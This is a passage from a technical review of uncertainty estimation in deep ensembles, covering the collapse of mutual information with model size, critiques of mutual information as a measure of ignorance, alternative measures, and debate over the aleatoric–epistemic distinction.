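In deep ensembles, average mutual information (MI) did not reliably fall with more training data and rarely rose with network size. Fellaji and colleagues trained ten-member ensembles of fully connected networks on nested training sets. Adding data lowered MI in every case on MNIST, in 88% of cases on house numbers and in 42% on CIFAR-10. Enlarging the network raised MI in no cases on MNIST, 17% on house numbers and 15% on CIFAR-10.

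The data principle can be proved, but only for an exact posterior and only on average. Let Y be the label of a test input and Y′ the next training label. If the two are independent given the parameters, the expected fall in MI from learning Y′ equals I(Y; Y′), the information one label carries about the other, which cannot be negative. A particular label can still raise MI. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to hypothesis g, under which a picture is certainly a cat, and 1% to hypothesis h, under which it is certainly a dog. MI is 0.056 nats. The next training label, for another picture, has a 1% chance of being "dog" under g and a 99% chance under h. If it is "dog", the hypotheses become equally likely and MI rises to 0.693. The model gives this outcome only a 2% probability, and otherwise MI drops to 0.001, so the expected MI after the label is 0.015.

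A poor prior can cause a violation of the data principle even when the posterior is exact. The proof averages over labels weighted by the model's own predictions, but if h is true, the surprising label occurs 99% of the time and MI nearly always rises. Fellaji and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles can break the principle only because they approximate the posterior badly is therefore too strong.

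The model principle has less support. Fellaji and colleagues prove only that a full model has at least as much MI as a weighted average over its restricted versions, and they consider this result hard to interpret when comparing two particular models. The theory of very wide networks predicts some decline, because one part of the variance among members shrinks with width while the other stays constant. A modest fall in disagreement as models grow therefore does not prove that something has gone wrong.

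### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch derived the collapse for a case in which it has to happen. Divide a large collection of networks into groups of M networks each, and treat each group's averaged prediction as the prediction of one member. Adding and subtracting the mean entropy of the groups' predictions splits the MI of the whole collection in two:

MI of all networks = (total entropy − mean entropy of groups) + (mean entropy of groups − average entropy of networks)

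The first bracket is the disagreement between groups, and the second is the average disagreement within them. This decomposition is the chain rule of mutual information. As M grows, each group's average prediction approaches the average over all the networks that training could produce. The groups then predict alike, so the first bracket tends to zero and all the remaining disagreement is within the groups.

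The imaginary population used earlier, split evenly between two confident answers, shows how fast this happens. With a very large number of groups, its MI of 0.637 nats divides as follows:

| Networks per group | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.637 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.319 | 0.319 |
| 5 | 0.109 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.586 |

The within-group values are the expected mutual information (MI) of small ensembles, and the between-group values are how much small ensembles underestimate the population's MI. Kirsch's collapse and the downward bias of small ensembles are therefore two descriptions of the same quantity.

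Kirsch demonstrated the effect on a toy regression problem, using ten groups of networks and four noisy points from a sine curve. As the groups grew from 1 to 64 networks each, disagreement between them fell steadily, including in the gaps between the points. Random forests, which average many decision trees, behaved the same way, so the effect does not depend on neural networks.

In a more realistic test, Kirsch combined 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into progressively larger groups, from 24 single networks through 12 pairs to two groups of 12. (One caption calls them ResNet-50s, but the text and appendix describe Wide-ResNet-28-1, which is much smaller.) As the groups grew, MI on images of house numbers concentrated at lower values, and its AUROC for distinguishing them from CIFAR-10 slowly declined. Kirsch describes the loss as modest but large enough to cancel the advantage over simple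 baselines.

In this test, making the groups larger also makes them fewer. With ten classes, MI can reach 2.30 nats across 24 separate networks but at most 0.693 across two groups, and two predictions give a rougher estimate of disagreement than 24. The toy problem isolates the effect of group size better because it always had ten groups. An engineer with 24 networks could compute MI over all of them without grouping them, so the result matters in practice mainly if something similar happens inside a single large network.

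### A hypothesis about single networks

Kirsch proposes that a large network might already average many partial predictors, and calls this implicit ensembling. A wide layer adds up the contributions of many units, and many image networks average their features over the regions of a picture. An ensemble of such networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles.

If so, MI should fall with width while accuracy stays about the same. Kirsch tested this on MNIST with ensembles of ten networks, starting from hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and widening both. Pictures of clothing served as the OOD data:

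| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mean MI, digits | Mean MI, clothing | AUROC of MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×4 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

The pattern fits the implicit ensembling hypothesis, but Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations fit it too. Kirsch's appeal to infinitely wide networks does not strengthen the hypothesis, because ordinary networks keep part of their random starting function at any width. Disagreement can also shrink without an increase in size, since the small networks in Young's experiment lost almost all of theirs through longer training.

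### Confident members leave little room for MI

Christensen and colleagues found that the arithmetic of the decomposition partly explains the shrinkage. With a finite number of members, some pairs of average entropy and MI cannot occur. If five members classify pictures as cat or dog and each is certain of its answer, as happens far out on a ray, average entropy is zero and MI can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. MI can fall between 0 and 0.500 only if at least one member is uncertain, which raises the average entropy.

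The most efficient way is for four members to be certain of "cat" while the fifth gives "dog" a probability of s. If h is the entropy of a two-class prediction, average entropy is h(s)/5 and total entropy is h(s/5):

| s | Average entropy | MI | MI as a share of total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.033 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.186 | 57% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 100% |

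These are the highest possible shares for their levels of total entropy. The maximum share tends to zero as the averaged prediction approaches certainty. With five members and two classes, MI is always smaller than average entropy when total entropy is below about 0.26 nats. With ten members, that threshold is about 0.10 nats.

For M members, average entropy along this curve peaks at ln(2)/M, when s is 0.5. The peak is 0.139 nats for five members and 0.069 for ten. The impossible pairs all have average entropy below this peak, so a larger ensemble has fewer of them.

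For two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove that the boundary consists of cases where at most one member gives a probability other than 0 or 1. If two members do, shifting probability from one to the other can lower the average entropy without changing the averaged prediction. For example, two members that give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have an average entropy of 0.41 nats. Shifting 0.1 from the second to the first gives 1.0 and 0.7, which lowers the average entropy to 0.31 nats and keeps the averaged prediction at 0.85. For three or more classes, the shape of the boundary is still a conjecture, supported by simulations.

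They then trained ensembles of EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers, with 4 to 41 million parameters per network. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST for training, with the last three classes of each held out as OOD data. Larger networks had lower average entropy and lower MI, and MI's share of total entropy fell to about 20% for the largest. Larger networks were also more accurate and better at OOD detection. Average entropy often detected the held-out classes better than MI did.

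The boundary can explain only part of this decline. It caps MI, but the MI of real predictions may be well below the cap, and Christensen and colleagues do not present it as the only cause. Adding ensemble members raised MI's share, as the theory predicts. But small ensembles also underestimate MI, and the jackknife correction does not guarantee an unbiased share, so this result does not show how much the boundary contributes.

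### Agreement built into the architecture

Members can also agree because their architecture limits how much they can differ. Graph neural networks make predictions about items connected in a network, such as points on a road map or atoms in a molecule. Message-passing networks, a common type, repeatedly combine each item's data with its neighbours' data. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested five-member ensembles of these networks on eight data sets and found almost no disagreement on any of them.

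On classification tasks, an ensemble gave the correct label less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with about 20% in well-known image experiments. Mutual information rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum. Vieira and colleagues also tested two data sets on parts of the graph whose structure differed from the training part. Errors grew, but the ensemble's advantage stayed below 3%. On a map of traffic speeds, the ensemble's log loss was 2.39, worse than the 1.37 of a constant prediction. A Gaussian process on the same road network scored 0.98, and its uncertainty rose with distance from the measured points.

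The members had learned nearly the same function with different weights. When Vieira and colleagues averaged those weights into one network, that network generally did worse than a single member.

Their explanation is that message passing makes neighbouring nodes' predictions similar. They measure roughness by the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences between the predictions of connected nodes. If every member fits the training nodes exactly and the members' average energy is at most ρ, then the total variance among members is at most

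(ρ − E_min) / λ

where E_min is the lowest energy that fits the training labels, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. Take three nodes in a row, with training labels of 0 and 1 at the ends. A prediction of 0.5 + e in the middle has an energy of 0.5 + 2e², so E_min is 0.5 and λ is 2. If ρ is 0.6, the variance at the middle node cannot exceed 0.05.

The theorem assumes that predictions are smooth but does not prove that training makes them so. It also does not explain why a Bayesian version of the same kind of network did better on the traffic data. But it identifies a cause of agreement unrelated to model size. A smooth architecture, like a periodic kernel, encodes an assumption about the world, and the resulting confidence is justified only to the extent that the assumption holds.

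### What collapse costs a detector

MI can fall without worsening detection, because AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked. In Kirsch's width experiment, mean MI fell by 76% on digits but only by 52% on clothing. The ratio of clothing MI to digit MI therefore rose from about 6 in the narrowest networks to about 11 in the widest, and the AUROC of MI rose from 0.824 to 0.848. The AUROC of total entropy also rose, from 0.833 to 0.851, and was slightly higher than that of MI at every width.

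Detection gets worse when disagreement shrinks more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, or when the remaining differences are mostly noise. Detection declined when Kirsch regrouped the 24 networks, and it failed in the hole that Fellaji and Pennerath found on CIFAR-10. Even where AUROC improves, a disagreement threshold chosen for narrow networks will let more unfamiliar inputs pass when wide networks replace them.

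A fall in MI may also be partly accurate, because larger models usually make smaller errors. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compares the declines in disagreement and error for models that predict the next token. It measures disagreement as the reduction in loss from combining the members, which behaves much like MI when predictions are close. The rest of the avoidable loss comes from errors that the ensemble cannot reveal, including those its members share.

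Disagreement and the hidden error both fell roughly as power laws in model size. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced disagreement by about 31% and the hidden error by about 42%. Disagreement therefore accounted for a growing share of the error even as it shrank. The size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of how inherently unpredictable text is. These figures are averages over text, so they do not show whether disagreement ranks unfamiliar inputs correctly.

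### Two attempts to restore disagreement

Fellaji and colleagues tried to restore disagreement by giving each member a slight bias towards a different class. With ten classes, they train ten members, and the member assigned to class c minimises the conflictual loss:

L_c = −Σ [ln p(y | x) + λ ln p(c | x)]

where the sum runs over the training examples. They set λ to 0.05, which has the same effect as adding one false example of class c for every 20 real ones. Without any real data, each member would become certain of its own class, and MI would reach its maximum of ln 10.

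The method largely restored both principles. Average MI moved in the expected direction in at least 96% of cases on all three data sets. The effect on detection was less consistent:

| Training data | OOD data | MI, ordinary | MI, conflictual | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, conflictual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.014 | 0.245 | 0.883 | 0.862 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.079 | 0.427 | 0.772 | 0.782 |
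| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.102 | 0.507 | 0.691 | 0.742 |

The MI values are for familiar test images, and all figures are averages over many network and training-set sizes, including very small ones. On MNIST, MI rose more than seventeenfold while AUROC fell. On CIFAR-10, AUROC did improve. Accuracy improved slightly on all three data sets, but MI became worse at identifying wrong predictions on all of them. The largest drop was on house numbers, where the AUROC for this task fell from 0.826 to 0.782.

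Some of the added disagreement carries no information about novelty. Even on a perfectly learned training image, the loss is lowest when a member gives about 95% to the correct class and 5% to a class specific to that member. Ten such members have an MI of about 0.10 nats on an image they all classify correctly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had a similar problem with a different method, a penalty that encourages members to differ. It increased disagreement at every model size, but mostly by making the individual members worse.

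Kirsch's remedy, implicit ensemble extraction, is to look for several predictors inside one trained network. For MNIST, Kirsch started with a single network of width ×64 and learned ten masks, each of which keeps only some rows and columns of the network's weights. Kirsch trained the masks to classify the training digits well and to differ from one another. The resulting sub-networks had nearly as much MI as ten separately trained networks of the same width, and their AUROC approached that of a narrower ensemble. However, their total entropy detected clothing less well than the original network's entropy.

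The method avoids training ten networks, but it does not restore the lost disagreement, because the ensemble it imitates already has the low mutual information of wide networks. It is also weak evidence for implicit ensembling. The objective rewards masks that differ, so training could create new disagreement instead of recovering disagreement that the full network had averaged away.

For large pretrained image classifiers, Kirsch skipped the masks and removed the step that averages features over the picture, so that each tile of the image gave its own prediction and served as an ensemble member. Kirsch tested whether the tiles' MI could identify predictions to reject on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes. With 49 tiles, rejecting predictions by MI gave ResNets better accuracy and log loss than rejecting them by plain entropy, but worse calibration. On a vision transformer,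 ordinary MI did worse than a version that gave higher-scoring tiles more weight. Kirsch calls these results "mixed but promising". The experiments did not test OOD detection, and tiles can disagree because one shows a dog and another shows the grass beside it.

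## Does mutual information measure ignorance?

An ensemble can have low MI because it is small, confident or smooth, even where it lacks knowledge. Wimmer and colleagues object on more basic grounds, arguing that MI would be the wrong measure of ignorance even if we could compute it exactly from a complete description of the learner's beliefs.

### Beliefs about a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ. A second-order distribution describes a learner's belief about the coin by giving a weight to each possible value of θ. It is a distribution over distributions, because each value of θ defines a distribution over heads and tails. For a classifier, θ becomes a list of class probabilities, and the ensemble members' predictions stand in for a few samples from this second-order distribution.

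Total entropy is then the entropy of the average bias, and average entropy is the weighted mean of the entropies of all the possible biases. Wimmer and colleagues measure both in bits, so a toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1. These are the values for five beliefs, four of which come from their paper:

| Belief about the bias | Total entropy | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
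| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Half "always heads", half "always tails" | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.039 |
| Uniform from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.043 |

Total entropy is 1 bit for every belief that is symmetric around 0.5, whether the learner knows the coin to be fair or has never seen it. Any information about the learner's ignorance therefore has to come from MI.

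### What a measure of ignorance should do

Wimmer and colleagues list properties that they think any measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have:

- None of the three is ever negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the learner is sure of the bias.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for the uniform belief.
- Spreading a belief out without moving its mean does not lower epistemic or total uncertainty. A strict version requires both to rise.
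- Moving a belief towards 50:50 without changing its spread does not lower aleatoric or total uncertainty. This also has a strict version.
- Moving a belief anywhere without changing its spread leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

MI is never negative, and it is zero for a learner who is sure of the bias. For the uniform belief, which people often use to represent complete ignorance, MI is 0.28 bits, far below its maximum of 1 bit. The average entropy is 0.72 bits, so on the usual reading most of the uncertainty is aleatoric before the learner has seen a single toss. MI reaches its maximum for the belief split between "always heads" and "always tails". Wimmer and colleagues argue that a learner with this belief is not completely ignorant, because the learner has ruled out every bias except two.

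MI also changes when a belief moves without changing width. The last two beliefs in the table are equally wide, but the one further from 0.5 has the higher MI. Wimmer and colleagues argue that if uncertainty should depend on location, the belief centred on 0.5 should have the higher value, since it gives more weight to less predictable coins. But they overstate the effect. They give 0.08 bits for the interval from 0.45 to 0.85, while integrating the entropy over it gives 0.043. Even a uniform belief from 0.6 to 1.0, at the edge of the range, gives only 0.068.

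They conclude that MI measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. Ensembles show the same contrast. If five members give "cat" probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, their predictions cover most of the possible range, yet MI is only 0.26 bits. MI rises to 0.89 bits if three members give 0.99 and two give 0.01.

### A counterexample that fails

MI satisfies the requirement about spreading a belief out, which the preprint also says it violates. Total entropy depends only on the belief's mean, so spreading the belief without moving its mean leaves total entropy unchanged. Because entropy is concave, replacing one bias with several that have the same average cannot raise the average entropy. MI is total entropy minus average entropy, so it cannot fall. For example, widening the belief from 0.3–0.7 to 0–1 raises MI from 0.04 to 0.28 bits.

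The preprint's example moves from an even split between biases of 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform belief. This changes the mean from 0.70 to 0.50, so the requirement does not apply. MI also rises, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. In their 2023 conference slides, Wimmer and colleagues gave examples only for the uniform belief and the shifted one. Sale, Hofman and colleagues, including Wimmer, prove in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) that a spread that leaves the mean unchanged always raises MI.

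The mistake has nevertheless spread. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) repeats it in claiming an advantage for its approximation to MI over the exact value. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) gives it as one of its reasons for using variance instead of MI.

MI violates the requirement that the uniform belief score highest, but that requirement conflicts with the strict version of the spreading requirement, which says that spreading a belief must raise epistemic uncertainty. Take the uniform belief and replace each possible coin of bias θ with a two-headed coin with probability θ and a two-tailed coin otherwise. The chance of heads stays the same in every case, so this is a mean-preserving spread, and it produces the split belief. The strict version therefore requires the split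 belief to score above the uniform one. Under the weak version, the uniform belief can score highest only if the two beliefs tie. No measure can satisfy both the strict version and the requirement about the uniform belief, so MI's ranking of these two beliefs is weak evidence against it.

### Can the parts be added?

Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. They argue that before the first coin toss, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both maxima are 1 bit, the aleatoric part must be zero for the sum to hold. But if the coin is fair, its tosses have 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty. Total minus epistemic uncertainty is then at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, and approaches it as the learner gathers data.

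MI avoids this contradiction only because it starts at 0.28 bits under the uniform belief, which leaves an average entropy of 0.72 bits whatever the coin. Average entropy is the learner's current estimate of the coin's true entropy, and it depends on what the learner does not yet know. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a two-headed one.

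Their experiments show this dependence in neural networks. They trained deep ensembles of ten members on between 1% and 100% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images, and repeated the test with a Laplace approximation, which draws networks from a Gaussian distribution around one trained network. In three of the four combinations of dataset and method, average entropy started high and fell as they added data. The test images stayed equally ambiguous, so part of the "aleatoric" estimate was uncertainty that more data could remove.

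In another test, networks were trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then tested on irregular polygons. The deep ensemble's average entropy and MI both rose. With the Laplace approximation, almost all of the increase was in MI, and total entropy was about five times the ensemble's. Uncertainty rose under both methods, but how it was split between average entropy and MI depended on how each method approximated the posterior.

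Sale and colleagues defend treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, with the loss-based definitions that Hofman and colleagues also use. Total uncertainty is the learner's lowest expected loss under its current belief, and epistemic uncertainty is the expected reduction in that loss from learning the coin's true bias. The remainder is aleatoric uncertainty, which equals average entropy under log loss. The two parts add up to the total by definition, but all three quantities are expectations under the learner's belief, so average entropy still does not measure the coin's actual randomness.

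### What the next label would reveal

Wimmer and colleagues accept that the values of MI are mathematically meaningful. One toss reveals a full bit about a coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed, because it settles which, but it reveals little about the bias of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed. MI is therefore higher for the first coin, which is the right ranking for choosing which example to label next, the purpose for which Houlsby and colleagues proposed the measure.

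The ranking changes if the learner can toss the coin more than once. Under the uniform belief, seven tosses reveal 1.03 bits about the bias on average, and ten reveal 1.23. Under the split belief, no number of tosses can reveal more than 1 bit, because there are only two possibilities. MI measures how much the next label would reveal, which can be small even when there is much to learn.

A uniform distribution may also represent ignorance poorly. Someone who has never seen the coin and someone who knows that a machine stamped it with a randomly chosen bias would both use the uniform belief, although the second person knows much more. Whether a belief is uniform also depends on which quantity it describes. If θ is uniform, the chance of two heads in a row, θ², has a 50% probability of being below 0.25, but someone who started with a uniform belief about θ² would put that probability at 25%.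 Sale and colleagues call the requirement about the uniform belief controversial, and Wimmer and colleagues themselves suggest that ordinary probability may not be able to represent ignorance.

Jain and Bates defend the change in mutual information when a belief moves, arguing that the same spread matters more near certainty.

### Three alternatives

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that MI compares each member with the averaged prediction, as if that average were the truth. Under the split belief, the average is a fair coin, which the learner has ruled out. They compare the members with one another instead, using the expected pairwise KL divergence:

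K = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ) = MI + (1/M) Σₘ KL(p̄ ‖ pₘ)

K is never smaller than MI. Adding K to average entropy gives a new total that rises when a belief spreads out, while total entropy stays the same. K also has no upper limit, so the aleatoric part no longer has to be zero when the epistemic part is at its maximum.

The loss-based definition makes their objection to the average less convincing. The averaged prediction is the forecast with the lowest expected log loss, and people can use it without believing it is true. K is the expected extra loss from forecasting with one randomly chosen member when another is correct. It also responds more strongly than MI to disagreement between confident members. In the earlier three-to-two votes, raising the members' confidence from 70% to 99% multiplies MI by about eight and K by about 13.

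Sale and colleagues propose label-wise variance, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the variances. Its epistemic part is the same sum that Hofman and colleagues derive from the Brier score:

Σₖ Var(pₖ)

This sum stays the same when a belief moves without changing its spread. But it still scores the split belief above the uniform one, as any measure that rises with every spread must, so Grünefeld and colleagues are wrong to say that variance avoids all the violations they list for MI. In Sale and colleagues' own OOD tests, the AUROCs of variance and MI differed by at most 0.013.

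Variance also shows which classes the ensemble members disagree about. In Sale and colleagues' example, a body scan shows several tumours, and the network is unsure about lung cancer and lymphoma but not melanoma, so a doctor could label more examples of only the first two. Toure and Stephens point out that MI can also be split by class, because it equals the sum over classes of E[pₖ log(pₖ / p̄ₖ)].

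Toure and Stephens also identify a drawback of making variance independent of location. The variance of pₖ cannot exceed p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ), so a class with an average probability of 1% can contribute at most 0.0099, however much the members disagree about it. This matters when the rare class is a dangerous disease. They therefore score each class by its term in the approximation that Jain and Bates also derived, ½ Var(pₖ) / p̄ₖ. However, this term exaggerates extreme disagreement. For the same class, it reaches its maximum of 0.495 nats when one member in a hundred is certain of the class and the rest are certain it is absent, but the class then contributes only 0.046 nats to the exact MI.

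A more radical alternative is to drop the weights. A credal set is a set of distributions that the learner considers possible, without any claim about which are more likely. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) compares this reading of an ensemble with the Bayesian one. A learner who knows nothing about a coin has the whole range from 0 to 1 as a credal set, and one who knows that a machine chose the bias at random can still use a uniform distribution. One way to measure the epistemic part is to subtract the lowest entropy in the set from the highest:

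maximum of H(p) − minimum of H(p), over all p in the set

The lowest entropy then serves as the aleatoric part. It is explicitly a lower bound, as Wimmer and colleagues' argument about addition requires.

The table applies all four measures to the coin. For the credal set, only the range of possible biases counts, and the set includes all mixtures of the distributions in it:

| Measure | Uniform 0 to 1 | Split | Uniform 0.3 to 0.7 | Uniform 0.45 to 0.85 |
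|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI (bits) | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.039 | 0.043 |
| Pairwise KL (bits) | 0.72 | unlimited | 0.080 | 0.089 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Credal entropy gap (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

Only the credal measure gives complete ignorance its highest value, and it gives the split belief that same value. The shift changes every measure except variance, and it changes the credal measure far more than MI.

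The credal measure is also sensitive to a single ensemble member. If four members give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the fifth gives 0.5, the entropy gap is 0.92 bits, while MI is 0.23 bits.

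## Is the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty well founded?

Some critics of the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty argue that the concepts are incoherent. Others, including Wimmer and colleagues, argue that average entropy and mutual information are the wrong formulas for them. Still others argue that real ensembles estimate both quantities badly. These are separate claims, but writers often use evidence for one to support another. For example, a strong correlation between two measured scores may indicate poor estimates, but it cannot show that chance and ignorance are the same thing.

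### Noise that another feature would explain

Researchers usually call uncertainty aleatoric if more data would not remove it. Whether data can remove it depends on which features the data include. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature, x₁, but separate when a second, x₂, is added. Adding x₂ lowers aleatoric uncertainty because it explains what looked like noise, but raises epistemic uncertainty because the same examples are now spread over a larger space with more gaps.

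A chessboard makes this concrete. Row and column together determine the colour of a square, but the row alone leaves it at 50:50. Suppose one learner sees only rows and keeps a separate belief about the chance of black in each, while another sees both coordinates and keeps a belief for each square. Both start from the uniform belief, and the examples cover the board evenly. The entropies are in nats:

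| Features | Examples | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 64 | 0.646 | 0.048 |
| Row and column | 64 | 0.500 | 0.137 |
| Row | 6,400 | 0.693 | 0.001 |
| Row and column | 6,400 | 0.051 | 0.004 |

With 64 examples, adding the column as an input nearly triples mutual information and lowers average entropy. With 6,400 examples, the learner that sees only rows has learned everything it can, and its average entropy is still 0.693 nats. The average entropy of the learner that also sees the column is more than 90% lower.

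Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, credit this argument to the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who concluded in 2009 that the two words are labels modellers choose to tell others which uncertainties they will try to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues apply the argument to chatbots, whose input is a piece of text however long the conversation gets. This avoids a possible objection to the table example, that a new column creates a new problem with a new kind of input. Suppose a user asks when "the museum" opens without naming the city. The uncertainty is irreducible if the chatbot has to answer at once, but reducible if it can ask which city.

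Gruber and colleagues argue that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what counts as knowledge. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a die roll is random only to someone who does not track the die's exact motion. Quantum mechanics, by contrast, contains randomness that the theory treats as irreducible, but the usual decompositions treat both cases the same way.

### Relative, but still defined

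Defenders of the division accept most of this. Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat the two terms as relative to a setting, which includes the features, the model class and the data distribution. *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier, 2026) gives a longer defence. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), that paper argues that the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another, depending on whether the learner can get more data, more features or a richer model class. On this view, the critics have found flaws in particular mathematical frameworks, not in the distinction itself.

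The chessboard example suggests that the division can be useful even though it depends on what the learner can observe. A learner that sees only a square's row can predict its colour no better than a coin toss, and someone deciding whether to pay for more examples of that kind should know that they would not help.

The distinction also matters for what a system should do when it is uncertain. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) compares a clear photograph of an unfamiliar object with a photograph in which something hides the object. The system should ask a person about the unfamiliar object, since a person may recognise it, but should take another photograph of the hidden object, since nobody can identify it from the first. It could not choose between these responses using a single uncertainty score.

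Young makes a different argument against the usual account, which is that MI cannot be the measure of epistemic uncertainty if "epistemic" means reducible. In the hidden-coin experiment, Young's networks had almost no MI, although seeing the coin would have provided much information about the label. A defender of the usual account can answer that the uncertainty is aleatoric in this setting because the coin is not part of it. That answer is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the idea that MI measures everything anyone could find out.

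The defence is harder to sustain for OOD detection, because the setting has to specify where new data would come from. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of a car. More pictures of cats and dogs would never teach it what a car is, but a few labelled pictures of cars, and a new class for them, might do so quickly. Whether its uncertainty about the car is reducible therefore depends on which data would be collected. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) adds uncertainty about the domain as a third kind.

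### Definitions that disagree about the same model

Kirchhof and colleagues list nine schools of thought about aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Four of them define epistemic uncertainty, respectively, as the number of models that fit the data, the disagreement among those models, distance from the training data, and total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty.

They give the example of a belief split between "always heads" and "always tails", and argue that its epistemic uncertainty is maximal if the term means disagreement but close to zero if it means the number of remaining models. They mistakenly attribute the second answer to Wimmer and colleagues' axioms, whose spreading requirement does not let the split belief score below the uniform one. Counting models and measuring disagreement do still conflict.

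Their other example concerns aleatoric uncertainty. A model has to predict the probability that y = 1 as a straight-line function of an input x between 0 and 10, but the true relationship is not a straight line. Suppose, for example, that y is always 1 when x lies between 2.5 and 7.5 and always 0 elsewhere. The pattern is symmetric about 5, so the best line is flat at 0.5. With unlimited data, every member of an ensemble would learn that line, so average entropy would be 0.693 nats at every input and MI would be zero.

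One published definition of aleatoric uncertainty is the risk that remains for the best model in the chosen class, which makes all 0.693 nats aleatoric. Another is the randomness of the label at each input, which makes none of them aleatoric because x determines y. Average entropy follows the first definition. Hüllermeier and Waegeman favour the second when they point out that a richer model class can also reduce uncertainty.

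Alamri and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on two classes with a curved boundary and known true probabilities. Logistic regression, which can fit only a straight boundary, gave predictions that were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, no matter how much data it was trained on. Neural networks with one or two hidden units had the same problem, but wider networks trained on 20,000 examples did not. Anyone who had tried only the small models would have mistaken the excess uncertainty for noise in the data.

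Each definition can still be coherent on its own, but two papers can use the same word for quantities that differ by 0.693 nats on the same problem. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic", but they ask authors to follow them with an exact definition and to start from the task the score will be used for.

### More quantities than names

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most complete case against the division. It argues that two terms cannot cover the four things researchers want to discuss: how uncertain a model's prediction is, how much that uncertainty would fall with more data, how well the model predicts, and how scattered the data are.

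"Aleatoric" can mean the entropy that the model's prediction would have after infinite data, the entropy of the process that generated the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, or the average entropy computed now. The first two differ in the straight-line example, where the model's prediction would still have an entropy of 0.693 nats after infinite data, but the labels have zero entropy once x is known.

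"Epistemic" can mean how much predictive entropy would fall with infinite data, the model's uncertainty about its parameters, or mutual information (MI). Parameters can stay uncertain after predictions have settled, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes a network's parameters but not its predictions.

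Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from a decision instead. Someone has to choose an action a before learning the outcome z, and a loss ℓ(a, z) measures the consequences. After n training examples, the model's belief about z is pₙ. As in Sale and colleagues' definition, its uncertainty is the lowest expected loss under that belief:

h[pₙ] = minₐ E[ℓ(a, z)], with z drawn from pₙ

h is the variance for a numerical guess scored by squared error and the entropy for a probability forecast scored by log loss. The loss in a given decision therefore determines which measure is right.

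The reducible part of the uncertainty is the expected fall after m more examples:

h[pₙ] − E[h[pₙ₊ₘ]]

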